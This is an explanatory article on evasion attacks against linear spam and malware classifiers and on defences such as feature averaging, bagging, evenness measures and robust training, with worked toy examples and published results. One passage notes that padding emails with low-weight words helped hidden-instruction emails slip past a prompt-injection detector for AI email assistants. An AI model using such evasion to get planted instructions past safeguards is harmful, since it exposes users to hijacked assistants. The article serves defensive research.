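# Feature weighting and feature cross-substitution in evasion-resistant classifiers

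## What does it take to evade a classifier by changing features?

Feature weighting and feature cross-substitution are topics in adversarial machine learning, which studies learning systems that face opponents. Both concern classifiers, programs that sort items into categories, in settings where somebody benefits from a wrong answer. Spam filters and malware detectors are the standard examples. After a classifier has been trained, the sender of a malicious item can keep altering it until the classifier labels it harmless, which researchers call evasion. Feature weighting is how heavily a classifier relies on each property it measures. Kołcz and Teo (2009) proposed spreading that reliance over many properties, so that an attacker has to change more of them. In feature cross-substitution, the attacker achieves the same end with a different property, such as a synonym. Li and Vorobeychik (2014),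 in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification*, proposed training classifiers to account for such substitutions.

### A filter with five words

A feature is one measured property of an item. In a simple spam filter each feature records whether an email contains a given word, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the filter ignores word order and repetition. A linear classifier multiplies each feature x_i by a number w_i, its weight, sums the results and adds a constant b, the bias:

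score = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + … + w_nx_n + b

If the score is above 0, the email counts as spam, so a positive weight marks a word as a sign of spam and a negative weight as a sign of legitimate mail. The filter learns the weights from labelled emails. In a naive Bayes filter, long the most popular kind, a word's weight is roughly the logarithm of how many times more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail. A weight of 4 means about 55 times as often, and a weight of 0.5 about 1.6 times. Other training methods, such as support vector machines and logistic regression (also known as maximum entropy, or maxent), choose the weights differently, but the score the attacker has to lower is still a weighted sum.

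Suppose a spam filter has a bias of −3 and gives "pills" a weight of 4 and "free", "offer", "click" and "today" a weight of 0.5 each. An email with all five words scores 4 + 2 − 3 = 3 and goes to the spam folder. Deleting "pills" lowers the score to −1, so the email reaches the inbox after one edit. Deleting the other four words instead would leave a score of 1, and the email would still be caught. The filter depends mostly on one feature. Sharing the same total weight equally among the five words would force an attacker to make more edits, which is the idea behind Kołcz and Teo's defence.

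The filter's owner might try to catch the edited email by raising the bias to −1.5. The email would then score 0.5 and count as spam again, but so would every legitimate newsletter containing "free", "offer", "click" and "today". Raising the bias reduces false negatives (spam labelled as legitimate) but increases false positives (legitimate email labelled as spam). This is a poor trade in spam filtering, since losing a real email usually does far more harm than reading an unwanted one.

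### Inserting and obfuscating words

An attacker can change a yes/no word feature in two directions. Word obfuscation turns a 1 into a 0. For example, the spammer writes "vi@gra", which a human reader understands but the filter doesn't match. Word insertion turns a 0 into a 1 by adding words that are typical of legitimate mail. This lowers the score only if the added words have negative weights. Suppose the toy filter had also learned weights of −1 for "meeting", "minutes" and "agenda". The spammer could then keep "pills" in the original spam and add all three words, which would lower its score from 3 to 0, no longer above the threshold.

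Without those extra words, the toy filter has no negative weights, so inserting words can't help an attacker evade it. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) describes real spam filters trained under the same restriction. Without this restriction, appending 7 words to each message always evaded a filter trained on a 2006 collection of email, and 4 words were enough for a 2007 collection. With the restriction, appending words never helped, but accuracy on ordinary mail fell and attackers could still use obfuscation.

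Both tricks are still in use. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle* (2025) draws on more than a year of monitoring by the networking company's security researchers. It documents phishing emails with zero-width characters between the letters of "Norton LifeLock", and others with hidden French words that misled Microsoft's language detection. Invisible text lets the attacker change many features without altering the visible sales pitch, but it is much more common in spam than in legitimate mail, which makes it a possible sign of spam. Obfuscation can do more damage to newer filters than to linear ones. A linear word filter treats a misspelled word as absent, but in the tests of *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), replacing a word with an unrecognised token hurt the filters more than deleting the word.

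### The worst-case attack

How few edits could an attacker get away with? Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, answer this for a linear filter by assuming an attacker who knows every weight and may change at most n_max words. The attacker looks for the altered message x′ with the lowest possible score, subject to Σ|x′_i − x_i| ≤ n_max. With yes/no features the solution is short:

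1. Sort the features by the absolute size of their weights, largest first.
2. Go down the list. If a word is present and its weight is positive, remove or obfuscate it. If a word is absent and its weight is negative, insert it. Leave every other word alone.
3. Stop after n_max edits, or at the end of the list.

No other choice of edits does better, because each flip counts as one edit and lowers the score by |w_i| regardless of what else has changed. On the toy filter, the procedure removes "pills" first.

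Biggio and colleagues ran the attack on TREC 2007, a public collection of real email, using 10,000 messages for training and the next 10,000 for testing. They compared support vector machines and logistic regression, each with between 1,000 and 20,000 word features. Without an attack, the eight filters performed very similarly. Under attack, changing between 30 and 50 words per message, depending on the filter, was enough to get all the test spam through. The simulation edits lists of ones and zeros rather than actual emails, so nobody checked whether a message with 50 altered words would still work as an advertisement. The number of changed words is therefore best read as a lower limit on the attacker's effort.

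### How much the attacker has to know

Real spammers rarely have the list of weights. They may have partial knowledge, from educated guesses or from sending test messages, or none. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much each level of knowledge helped against two filters trained on about half a million labelled Hotmail messages. Their measure was the number of inserted words needed to get half of the currently blocked spam through.

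| How the attacker chooses words | Words needed, naive Bayes | Words needed, maxent |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | makes detection more likely | makes detection more likely |
| Most frequent words in ordinary English | 898 | 845 |
| Frequent in ordinary English, relatively rare in spam | 112 | 149 |
| First helpful words found with test messages | 59 (about 3,100 tests) | 20 (about 4,300 tests) |
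| Best helpful words found with test messages | 29 (about 62,000 tests) | 9 (about 69,000 tests) |

The figures for guessed words come from the most effective of four word lists. For the tests, the attacker starts with one email that passes the filter and one that it blocks, and changes the first into the second one word at a time until the label flips. The messages just before and after the flip differ by one word and usually lie close to the boundary, so they make good probes. If adding a dictionary word to the barely blocked message gets it through, that word has a negative weight.

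The two columns show how extreme weights affect evasion. At the same false positive rate, the maxent filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. The average negative weight was about the same in both filters, but maxent's most negative weight was nearly five times as large, and that one word supplied 63% of what a typical blocked spam needed to get through. An attacker who guesses gains little from a few extreme weights because they have no way to find them. An attacker who can send test messages does find them, and then needs only 9 words to get past the maxent filter, compared with 29 for naive Bayes.

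The evidence on random words is mixed. In *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004), Wittel and Wu padded one short spam message with random dictionary words. With 400 words added, SpamBayes, a free filter, accepted 858 of 1,000 versions as legitimate. With 100 common English words, it accepted 943. A second filter, CRM114, accepted none in either test. One source message is thin evidence, but the difference between the filters suggests that the effectiveness of uninformed padding depends a good deal on the filter and its training mail. More recent results agree with Lowd and Meek's. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) tests a linear detector for emails that carry hidden instructions to an AI assistant. Repeating the words with the most negative weights, among them "please", "design" and "minutes", reduced the share of attacks it caught,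 but random harmless padding did not.

Keeping a classifier's weights secret is a weak protection, since an attacker can train a substitute. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), attackers who fully knew a linear detector of malicious files almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 changes. Attackers who instead planned their changes against a substitute trained on only 100 samples of their own succeeded only slightly less often.

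### Putting a price on each change

Counting edits treats all words alike, and to a spammer they are not alike. Deleting the name of the product hurts sales more than adding "minutes" at the bottom. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, therefore gave each feature its own price. Let x be the ideal instance, the message the attacker would send if there were no filter, and x′ the message the attacker actually sends. The cost of the disguise is

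c(x′, x) = Σ a_i |x′_i − x_i|

where a_i is the loss from changing feature i by one unit. If every a_i is 1, the cost is just the number of edits. Later work mostly kept this cost function or some variation of it, including its assumption that each change is a separate loss, which ignores the possibility of swapping a word for a synonym.

Li and Vorobeychik add a cost budget, the highest cost at which evasion is still worthwhile. If every disguise the attacker finds exceeds the budget, the attacker sends the ideal instance unchanged. Li and Vorobeychik also limit the number of test messages, because each test requires sending real email. Suppose that removing "pills" costs 5, any other edit costs 1, and the budget is 4. The attacker can't evade the five-word filter, because removing all four weak words lowers the score by only 2 points and the message has to lose 3. Against the version with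 negative weights, the attacker can insert "meeting", "minutes" and "agenda" at a cost of 3, and the spam gets through. With costs included, it makes more sense for the attacker to start with the changes that lower the score most per unit of cost than with the largest weight.

Lowd and Meek study how hard it is to find the smallest change that evades a classifier without knowing its weights. They assume an attacker who knows the features, has one example of each label, and can otherwise only submit messages and observe their labels. The number of test messages may grow no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

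Evasion is easy when features are continuous and can take any value. The attacker needs to change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, |w_i|/a_i, because changing any other feature would lower the score by the same amount at an equal or higher cost. An attacker who knows the weights can find the exact solution, while one who doesn't can estimate them by changing each feature in turn until the label flips, and can get within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum cost for any ε above zero. This assumes that features have no upper limit. If a feature reaches a maximum before the label flips, the attacker also has to change the feature with the next highest ratio.

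Yes/no features are harder, since each can contribute only a fixed amount. Lowd and Meek prove that even deciding whether a given feature can ever change the label is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. They avoid this problem by not learning all the weights. When all edits count equally, their algorithm finds a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of edits. It starts with the legitimate email, treated as the ideal spam plus a list of edits, and shortens the list by undoing unnecessary edits and replacing any two edits with one new edit if the message still passes. If it stopped with more than twice the minimum number of edits, some edit in the best solution would lower the spam score more than two of the remaining edits combined, and the algorithm would have found that replacement. The guarantee does not hold when some edits count more than others.

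On the Hotmail filters, the algorithm did better than its guarantee. With 23,000 dictionary words to choose from, the median disguise took 23 edits against naive Bayes and 10 against maxent, and no disguise needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of edits. The median number of test messages was 261,000 for naive Bayes and 119,000 for maxent, which fell to 25,000 and 10,000 when the attacker used only the 1,000 most common words. These figures exclude the 16% of naive Bayes runs and 28% of maxent runs in which the search could not start, because swapping words in the body failed to isolate a single word that flipped the label. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues later showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) that, for continuous features, an attacker can use fewer test messages by searching directly for a disguise that needs only small changes, without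 reconstructing the weights.

### The filter's owner moves too

The attacks so far assume a fixed filter, but *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) had already framed the problem as a game between an attacker and a classifier, each with gains and penalties. The attacker knows the weights of a naive Bayes filter and looks for the set of changes that lowers the score far enough with the smallest total penalty. When changes carry different penalties, this is a version of the knapsack problem and so NP-hard, though rounding the weights makes a close approximation practical. In response, the classifier works out which spam messages an attacker would have disguised as each incoming email, and counts their probability as evidence of spam.

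Dalvi and colleagues tested their approach on a collection with 481 spam emails. The ordinary filter missed 94 of them before any attack and all 481 once the attacker could add up to 20 words. The filter that anticipated the attack missed 93, with no false positives. As Lowd and Meek objected, that result depends on the generous assumptions that the attacker has complete knowledge of the original filter, plays optimally, and does not know that the filter has been adjusted. When Dalvi and colleagues ran the game for further rounds, it did not stabilize. Words that the attacker overused became signs of spam, so the attacker dropped them, and a round later they were useful to the attacker again.

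## How did Kołcz and Teo spread weight across features, and does it help?

The weights of the toy filter's five words total 6, and "pills" accounts for 4 of that. Suppose the filter's owner gives every word an equal weight of 1.2 and leaves the bias at −3. A spam email with all five words still scores 6 − 3 = 3. Deleting "pills" now lowers the score only to 1.8, and deleting a second word lowers it to 0.6. The spammer has to delete three words instead of one to get the email into the inbox.

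But the even filter blocks some legitimate mail that the old one let through. A newsletter containing "free", "offer" and "click" used to score −1.5 and now scores 3.6 − 3 = 0.6, so the filter blocks it. The even filter also misses some spam that the old one caught. An email whose only listed word is "pills" used to score 1 and now scores −1.8, because "pills" had a large weight as good evidence of spam and the even filter gives it less.

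The owner can let the newsletter through by making the filter more lenient, but this loses some of the protection. With a bias of −4, the three-word newsletter passes and the spammer needs two edits. With a bias of −5, a newsletter with all four of the weaker words also passes, but the spammer again needs only one edit. No other choice of weights would avoid this, because the spam without "pills" and the four-word newsletter have identical features. Spreading weight helps only if the disguised spam still differs from legitimate mail in a feature the filter measures.

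### Averaging and reweighting

Kołcz and Teo (2009) presented their version of the idea in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness* at CEAS, a conference on email and spam. They were concerned that spammers can guess many of the most heavily weighted features reasonably well and change only those. Spreading the weight guards against this, though it may somewhat reduce accuracy on undisguised mail.

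In their abstract, Kołcz and Teo offer the averaging method, a method that reweights the features and needs less computation, and a way to measure a lower bound on a classifier's robustness. Ordinary test results can't supply that bound, because spammers designed any disguises in a test collection for whatever filter was running when the mail arrived, and a new filter will face disguises designed for it.

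In *Reflections on CEAS 2009*, Cormack (2009) described Kołcz and Teo's paper as dealing with training emails mislabelled through a user's mistake or a spammer's interference. The paper's abstract and later research instead treat the method as a defence against evasion, in which the attacker disguises an email after training rather than corrupting the training data.

Averaging has four steps:

1. Pick a random subset of the features and set all the others to zero in every training email.
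2. Train a linear classifier on the result.
3. Repeat with new random subsets until there are L classifiers.
4. Give each feature the mean of its L weights, counting a zero for each classifier that lacked the feature. Average the biases in the same way.

The result is again a single linear classifier. Training takes up to L times as long, but scoring an email takes no longer than before. Sutton and colleagues had developed the technique, which they called feature bagging, for training data that poorly represent the data a classifier is later used on, without considering an attacker. Kołcz and Teo borrowed it because random subsets often separate the strongest features from the weaker ones. When "pills" is missing from the training data, the learning algorithm gives larger weights to other words.

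The table shows this on the toy filter, with invented weights for three classifiers that have three words each.

| Word | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 | Mean weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pills | 4 | absent | absent | 1.33 |
| free | 0.5 | 2 | absent | 0.83 |
| offer | 0.5 | absent | 2 | 0.83 |
| click | absent | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| today | absent | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |

If every bias is −3, the averaged filter gives the five-word spam a score of about 2.67. The spammer now needs two edits, which bring the score down to 0.

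Averaging works here only because the weaker words gained weight when "pills" was absent. If their weights had each stayed at 0.5, averaging over many random subsets would have shrunk all five weights by about the same proportion, and "pills" would have dominated as much as before. So the method needs redundancy, meaning that spam containing "pills" must also contain other words that can serve as evidence in its place.

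The reweighting method avoids training many classifiers. According to the abstract, the owner trains one classifier, uses it to rescale the features, and trains again, which takes at most twice the usual computation. Rescaling matters because training methods such as support vector machines (SVMs) penalise large weights. If a feature has the value 0.5 instead of 1 when its word is present, it needs twice the weight to have the same effect on the score. Under the usual squared penalty, doubling the weight quadruples the penalty, so training makes the classifier rely less on that word and more on others.

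### Measuring evenness

To describe how a classifier distributes its weight, Kołcz and Teo used a function F(k), the share of the total absolute weight that belongs to the k heaviest features:

F(k) = (|w_(1)| + … + |w_(k)|) / (|w_1| + … + |w_n|)

The brackets around the index mean that the weights are sorted by absolute value, largest first. F(k) leaves out the bias because it belongs to no feature. If all the weights are identical, F(k) equals k/n. If one feature holds all the weight, F(k) is 1 for every k from 1 up. As k goes from 1 to 5, F(k) is 0.67, 0.75, 0.83, 0.92 and 1 for the original toy filter, and 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 for the even one.

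Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2010), in *Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, turned the curve into a single number, the weight evenness E:

E = 2/(n − 1) × [n − (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(n))]

E is 0 when one feature holds all the weight and 1 when all weights are equal. In the original toy filter, the values of F(k) add up to 4.17, so E = 2/4 × (5 − 4.17), or about 0.42. In the even filter they add up to 3, so E is 1. The averaged filter in the table has an E of 0.87. E equals 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the absolute weights, a measure of inequality used in economics, when that coefficient is scaled so that total inequality is 1.

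E is a limited measure of robustness for two reasons. First, it depends on the number of features, including useless ones. Adding five words with a weight of zero to the even toy filter would lower E from 1 to 0.44, though the spammer would still need three edits. E is therefore suitable for comparing classifiers that share a feature set, but not for comparing a filter based on 20,000 words with one based on a few hundred tests. Second, E ignores the bias. With a bias of −5, the even toy filter still has an E of 1, but a single edit defeats it.

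*Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2020) describes E and a more direct measure called hardness of evasion. This is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious item past the classifier, averaged over all malicious items. For the five-word spam it is 1 with the original weights, 3 with the even weights, and 1 again once the bias drops to −5. Its drawback is that it requires finding the best attack on every item, whereas E requires only the weights. Zhang and colleagues still used hardness of evasion because they knew of no way to estimate security without simulating attacks.

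Evenness scores from different papers may not be comparable. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) also uses E, but defines it as the average absolute weight divided by the largest absolute weight. By that definition, the original toy filter scores 0.3 instead of 0.42.

### Averaging on real email

Biggio and colleagues tested averaging, but not the reweighting method, on TREC 2007, an email collection they used again in their 2014 study. It contains 75,419 emails received between April and July 2007, two thirds of them spam. They trained on the first 20,000 emails in order of arrival and tested on the next 20,000, using 20,000 words as yes/no features. For both logistic regression and a linear SVM, they combined 5, 10 or 20 classifiers, each trained on a random 30%, 50% or 80% of the words.

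They also tried bagging, an older technique that varies the training emails instead of the words. Each classifier uses all 20,000 words but trains on its own random sample of emails, drawn with replacement, so some emails appear several times and others not at all. The final weights are again the mean of the classifiers' weights. Biggio and colleagues suspected this might even out the weights too, since a word that is highly predictive in the full collection may be less so in some of the samples. Because both techniques involve chance, they ran each version five times.

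Kołcz and Teo measured performance with AUC10%, which emphasizes filters that rarely block legitimate mail. AUC is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of spam caught against the share of legitimate mail blocked as the threshold varies. AUC10% counts only the part of the curve where at most 10% of legitimate mail is blocked, so its maximum is 0.1. Dividing it by 0.1 gives the average share of spam caught over that range, so a value of 0.0994 means 99.4%.

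They used the worst-case attack procedure described earlier. The table gives results for the single classifiers and some of the combinations, including the most even ones.

| Text filter | AUC10% before attack | E | Effect on worst-case robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, single | 0.0994 | 0.309 | (baseline) |
| 5 classifiers, 30% of words each | 0.0996 | 0.258 | no improvement |
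| 20 classifiers, 80% of words each | 0.0996 | 0.342 | slight improvement |
| 20 classifiers, bagging, 50% samples | 0.0997 | 0.346 | improvement |
| SVM, single | 0.0993 | 0.233 | (baseline) |
| 5 classifiers, 30% of words each | 0.0993 | 0.192 | no improvement |
| 20 classifiers, 30% of words each | 0.0992 | 0.251 | no improvement |
| 20 classifiers, bagging, 30% samples | 0.0997 | 0.274 | improvement |

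Spreading the weight hardly reduced accuracy here, and most combinations did slightly better than the single classifier even without an attack. But they spread the weight only a little, and it remained strongly uneven. The highest E, which is 1 when all weights are equal, was 0.346 for logistic regression, up from 0.309, and 0.274 for the SVM, up from 0.233.

With few classifiers and small subsets, averaging made the weights less even. Chance probably explains much of this. If five classifiers each have a random 30% of the words, a given word has a probability of 0.7^5, or about 17%, of appearing in none of them. About 3,400 of the 20,000 words then get a weight of zero, however useful they are. With 20 classifiers the probability falls below 0.1%, and E was indeed higher with 20 than with 5 at every subset size.

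Bagging, which Biggio and colleagues added for comparison, made both learning algorithms more robust to attack in every version tested. Averaging over random word subsets, the method Kołcz and Teo had proposed, did worse. Under attack, it slightly improved logistic regression with 10 or 20 classifiers, but not with 5, and it never made the SVM more robust, even in the versions where E rose.

### What the attacker knows matters more

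Biggio and colleagues also simulated attackers with less knowledge. A fully informed attacker would work through the features in descending order of absolute weight. To simulate an attacker who makes educated guesses, the researchers swapped n/2 randomly chosen pairs of features in that order. They used a completely random order for an attacker with no idea which words matter most.

| Attacker's knowledge of which words matter | Words changed to cut AUC10% to 0.08 |
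|---|---|
| Complete | fewer than 20 |
| Partial | more than 60 |
| None | more than 400 |

These figures for logistic regression hold for the single classifier and for combinations of 10. An AUC10% of 0.08 means the filter still catches 80% of spam on average over the range, so the attacker needs more edits to get everything through. The differences between the rows are far larger than any gain from averaging. Averaging and bagging improved logistic regression only slightly against the less informed attackers. For the SVM, averaging helped against the attacker with no knowledge, and bagging helped against both.

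Even the attacker with "no" knowledge has an unrealistic advantage. The simulation randomises the order of the words but checks the sign of each weight, so the attacker never inserts a word that raises the spam score or removes one that lowers it. Real spammers who pick words blindly make these mistakes, which is why adding random dictionary words made detection more likely in Lowd and Meek's tests. The figure of 400 is therefore probably too low for an attacker who is truly guessing.

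Even weights matter less when the attacker doesn't know the weights. Suppose the spammer deletes the toy filter's five words in random order. The even filter always fails after three deletions. The original filter fails when "pills" is deleted, which is equally likely to happen at any of the five deletions, so it also takes three on average. Equal weights prevent the spammer from succeeding with a lucky first deletion, but they don't increase the average number of deletions needed.

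### SpamAssassin's hand-tuned weights

A second experiment used SpamAssassin, a free spam filter. It is a linear classifier whose features are several hundred yes/no tests. Some tests look for a typical spam phrase or a malformed header of the kind that bulk-mailing software produces, and others report the output of a built-in text classifier. SpamAssassin's developers set the weights with a learning algorithm and then adjust them by hand, because they don't trust learned weights to withstand spammers.

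Biggio and colleagues compared these default weights with weights learned by logistic regression and an SVM. They discarded tests that applied to no email in the collection, which left 549 features. They used the first 10,000 emails of TREC 2007 to train the built-in text classifier, the next 20,000 to learn the weights, and the following 20,000 for testing.

| How the weights were set | AUC10% before attack | E |
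|---|---|---|
| SpamAssassin's defaults, tuned by hand | 0.0974 | 0.601 |
| Logistic regression, single | 0.0984 | 0.200 |
| Logistic regression, 20 classifiers, 30% of tests each | 0.0977 | 0.287 |
| SVM, single | 0.0983 | 0.147 |
| SVM, 20 classifiers, 30% of tests each | 0.0968 | 0.434 |
| SVM, 20 classifiers, bagging, full-size samples | 0.0985 | 0.162 |

SpamAssassin's hand-tuned default weights were by far the most even, and against a fully informed attacker they were much more robust than either single classifier. But before any attack they missed 2.6% of spam, averaged over the range of thresholds, compared with 1.6% for logistic regression. SpamAssassin's developers had apparently found through experience the same trade-off that Kołcz and Teo describe, and had gone further towards robustness than any of the learning algorithms.

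Averaging worked better here than on the text filters. For the SVM it raised E from 0.147 to as much as 0.434. Against strong attacks the averaged classifiers matched and sometimes beat the hand-tuned weights, while bagging made little difference. Biggio and colleagues explain the reversal by the structure of the features. Only nine of the 549 tests, the ones linked to the built-in text classifier, are highly informative, and a single classifier relies mostly on them. A classifier trained on a random 30% of the tests gets fewer than three of those nine on average and must use the other tests as well, whereas bagging gives every classifier all nine.

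Biggio and colleagues conclude that averaging improved both accuracy and robustness on SpamAssassin, but their figures support only the claim about robustness. Before the attack, all 18 averaged versions had a lower AUC10% than the single classifier with the same learning algorithm. The averaged SVM with the most even weights missed 3.2% of spam on average, compared with 1.7% for the single SVM. Redundancy probably explains why the text filters gave different results. Any one of their 20,000 words has many substitutes, while few of the other SpamAssassin tests can replace one based on the whole text.

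The hand-tuned default weights lost their advantage when the attacker knew less. The single learned classifiers were about as robust as the defaults against an attacker with partial knowledge, and more robust against random changes. This fits the toy calculation, in which even weights gave no average benefit against a spammer deleting words at random. An owner who expects mostly uninformed spammers would therefore gain little from even weights, which protect mainly against informed ones.

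The attacks are also harder to interpret than the ones on word filters, because the simulation counts every reversed test result as one change. Adding a word to an email is one change, but reversing a text classifier's result may take dozens of words, as the attacks on text filters showed. The number of changed tests is therefore a poor measure of how much work a spammer would have to do.

### Is evenness the cause?

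One argument for spreading weight evenly is that it limits how far a few edits can lower the score. An attacker who changes k yes/no features can lower the score by at most the combined absolute weight of the k heaviest features, which is F(k) times the total absolute weight. If two filters have the same total absolute weight and give a message the same score, the one with the lower F(k) has a smaller maximum drop after k edits. On the toy filter, the attacker can achieve this maximum drop because the message contains all five words and the attacker can delete any of them.

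With thousands of features the guarantee is much looser. The attacker can delete only spam words that the message contains and insert only harmless words that it lacks, so two filters with the same F(k) can differ greatly in how much of their weight is open to attack in a typical spam. They can also differ in total weight and bias, and so in how far above the threshold the spam starts. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether evenness makes real filters more robust.

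Biggio and colleagues report "a rather clear correlation" between evenness and robustness. The only exception was the SVM that averaging failed to help. In their tables, twenty SVMs trained on random 30% subsets of the words had an E of 0.251 and were no more robust than a single SVM. Twenty SVMs trained by bagging on full-size samples had an E of 0.252 and were more robust. The two filters had the same words, the same learning algorithm and practically the same evenness, so something besides evenness as E measures it must have contributed to the difference.

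Logistic regression, like the SVM, shows a mismatch between E and robustness. A combination of five classifiers, each using 80% of the words, had an E of 0.325, above the single classifier's 0.309, yet no combination of five improved robustness. The rise in E is small, though, so any effect on robustness might be small too.

The experiments could not isolate the effect of evenness either. Besides evenness, averaging and bagging change the bias, the total weight and the accuracy before the attack, any of which can affect how many edits a spammer needs. In the SVM comparison, the bagged filter had an AUC10% of 0.0996 and the averaged one 0.0992. Bagging may simply have placed spam further from the threshold. A direct test would compare filters that differ in evenness but match in accuracy and in the scores they give to undisguised spam.

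All of this evidence also comes from one collection of email, received over a few months in 2007. The text and SpamAssassin experiments use overlapping parts of it. The five repetitions redraw the random subsets and samples but keep the same division into training and test emails. They show that the results don't depend on a lucky draw of words, but they don't test how well the method works on other people's email or on later spam.

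*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) tested a combination of averaging and bagging on Drebin, a linear detector of Android malware whose yes/no features record details such as the permissions an app requests and the system functions it calls. The data contained 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps, and each of ten runs used 30,000 apps for training. The combined detector averaged 50 SVMs, each trained on half of 10,000 features and 80% of the training apps.

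Without an attack, the averaged detector caught more than 96% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, the best result in the comparison. Its largest absolute weight was about 1, compared with about 2.5 for a single SVM, so the most damaging single change did less than half as much harm. Averaging reduced some features' share of the total absolute weight much more than others'. The share for one function that reads text messages fell from 0.25% to 0.05%, while the share for a permission to use stored credentials fell only from 0.18% to 0.13%, and adding or removing that permission remained one of the attacker's preferred changes. A detector trained with limits on its weights spread them more evenly than the averaged one and was also harder to evade.

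That agrees with the idea that evenness helps, but a later comparison suggests that the evenness of the full list of weights is the wrong thing to measure. Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, tested five learning algorithms on two large collections of apps. They simulated attackers who only add features, since removing them can break an app, and compared each detector's robustness with how evenly its decisions relied on the features. They measured this reliance with several methods for explaining a classifier's decisions.

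The simplest method, the gradient, measures how much the score changes when a feature changes. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the feature's weight, so its evenness is the evenness of the weights. Melis and colleagues found that the gradient's evenness did not reliably indicate robustness. When they multiplied the gradient by the feature's value, the evenness of the result correlated strongly with robustness in both linear and nonlinear detectors. With yes/no features, this multiplication leaves out every feature absent from the app. Melis and colleagues applied it to harmless apps and to malware that the attacker had already altered, so it covers the features that contributed to the score, including those the attacker had added.

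This is still a correlation, and five algorithms provide few independent cases. It does fit the weakness in the arithmetic, where F(k) counts features that the attacker cannot exploit in a given message. It also makes the SVM result on TREC 2007 less puzzling, because averaging can even out the weights of thousands of words that rarely appear in spam, and that no spammer needs to insert, without affecting the few dozen changes an attacker would make. Exploitable features also differ in how easy they are to change. Equal weights don't reflect this difference, whereas some later methods put more weight on features that are hard to fake.

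## Can training limit how much weight one feature gets?

Averaging evens out the weights only as a side effect, and it barely did so on ordinary word filters. A more direct way is to change the training objective so that it penalises heavy reliance on any one feature. Globerson and Roweis did this in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006), three years before Kołcz and Teo's paper, by training classifiers to withstand the loss of whichever features matter most.

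### Training for the worst deletion

An SVM chooses its weights by adding up a loss for every training email. With a label y of +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail, the loss is

loss = max(0, 1 − y × score)

An email has zero loss if its score is on the correct side of 0 by at least 1. Otherwise, its loss is the amount by which the score falls short. Training adjusts the weights and bias to minimize the sum of the total loss and a penalty for large weights.

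Globerson and Roweis replace this with the loss after the worst possible deletion of K features:

worst-case loss = max(0, 1 − y × score + s)

Feature j contributes y × w_j × x_j towards the correct answer, and s is the sum of the K largest contributions in an email. The worst deletion is chosen separately for each email and never removes the bias.

Suppose K is 1 and the toy filter has two training emails: the spam with all five words, and the legitimate newsletter with "free", "offer" and "click".

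| Filter | Total loss, nothing deleted | Total loss, worst deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights, bias −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Equal weights of 1.2, bias −3 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Equal weights of 1.2, bias −4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The original filter has the lowest ordinary loss of the three. When a spammer can delete the word that adds most to the spam's score, the original filter has the highest loss, and the even filter with the more lenient bias has the lowest. Deletion doesn't increase the newsletter's loss, because removing words only lowers its score.

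Training now has a maximum inside a minimum, because the owner picks weights to minimise the damage that the deletions maximise. Globerson and Roweis remove the inner maximum using the standard result that the sum of the K largest numbers in a list c_1, …, c_d equals the smallest value of K × z + Σ max(0, c_j − z) over all z. Both steps are then minimisations, so a solver can handle them together as one quadratic program. The program is large, with roughly one variable for every feature of every training email, but it was practical for about a thousand emails and a thousand features.

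They tested the method on small training sets, where an SVM easily comes to depend on a few features. For handwritten digits, they used 12 pairs that an SVM often confuses, such as 4 and 9, with 50 training images per digit. When they blanked out up to 150 of the 784 pixels in the test images, the method's error rose more slowly than an ordinary SVM's.

The spam experiments used only 50 training emails at a time, drawn from either a public collection with 57 word features or one author's mailbox with 185. The method beat the SVM on the public collection even when no features were deleted. On the mailbox, it beat the SVM up to about 20 deletions, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class.

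These results are weaker evidence of resistance to evasion than the minimax formula suggests. In the digit tests the deletions were random, whereas an informed attacker would choose them. The owner also tuned K on held-out data with the same number of deletions as the test data, which assumes the owner knows how many features will be deleted. The method models only deletion, although inserting harmless words is often easier for spammers. It may still give some protection against insertion, because training also deletes the most reassuring words from legitimate emails, which discourages the large negative weights that inserted words exploit.

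### Matching the penalty to the attack

The deletion method computes a separate worst case for every email. A simpler defence builds the worst case into the penalty on the weights. The right penalty depends on what limits the attacker.

Suppose the attacker changes x into x′ and the absolute changes may add up to at most D. Mathematicians call this sum the l1 norm of the change. The score then falls by

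Σ w_i(x_i − x′_i) ≤ Σ |w_i| |x_i − x′_i| ≤ D × max |w_i|

The first step assumes that every change helps the attacker. The second replaces each weight with the largest absolute weight. If features have no upper or lower limit, the attacker can reach this bound by using all of D on the feature with that weight. The owner should therefore keep the largest absolute weight, called the infinity norm of the weights, small. An infinity-norm SVM uses this norm as its penalty.

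Other limits on the attacker lead to other penalties by the same reasoning.

| Limit on the attacker | Largest possible drop in score | Matching penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute changes add up to at most D (l1) | D × largest absolute weight | infinity norm |
| Square root of the summed squared changes is at most D (l2) | D × square root of the summed squared weights | l2 norm |
| No single change exceeds D (infinity norm) | D × sum of absolute weights | l1 norm |

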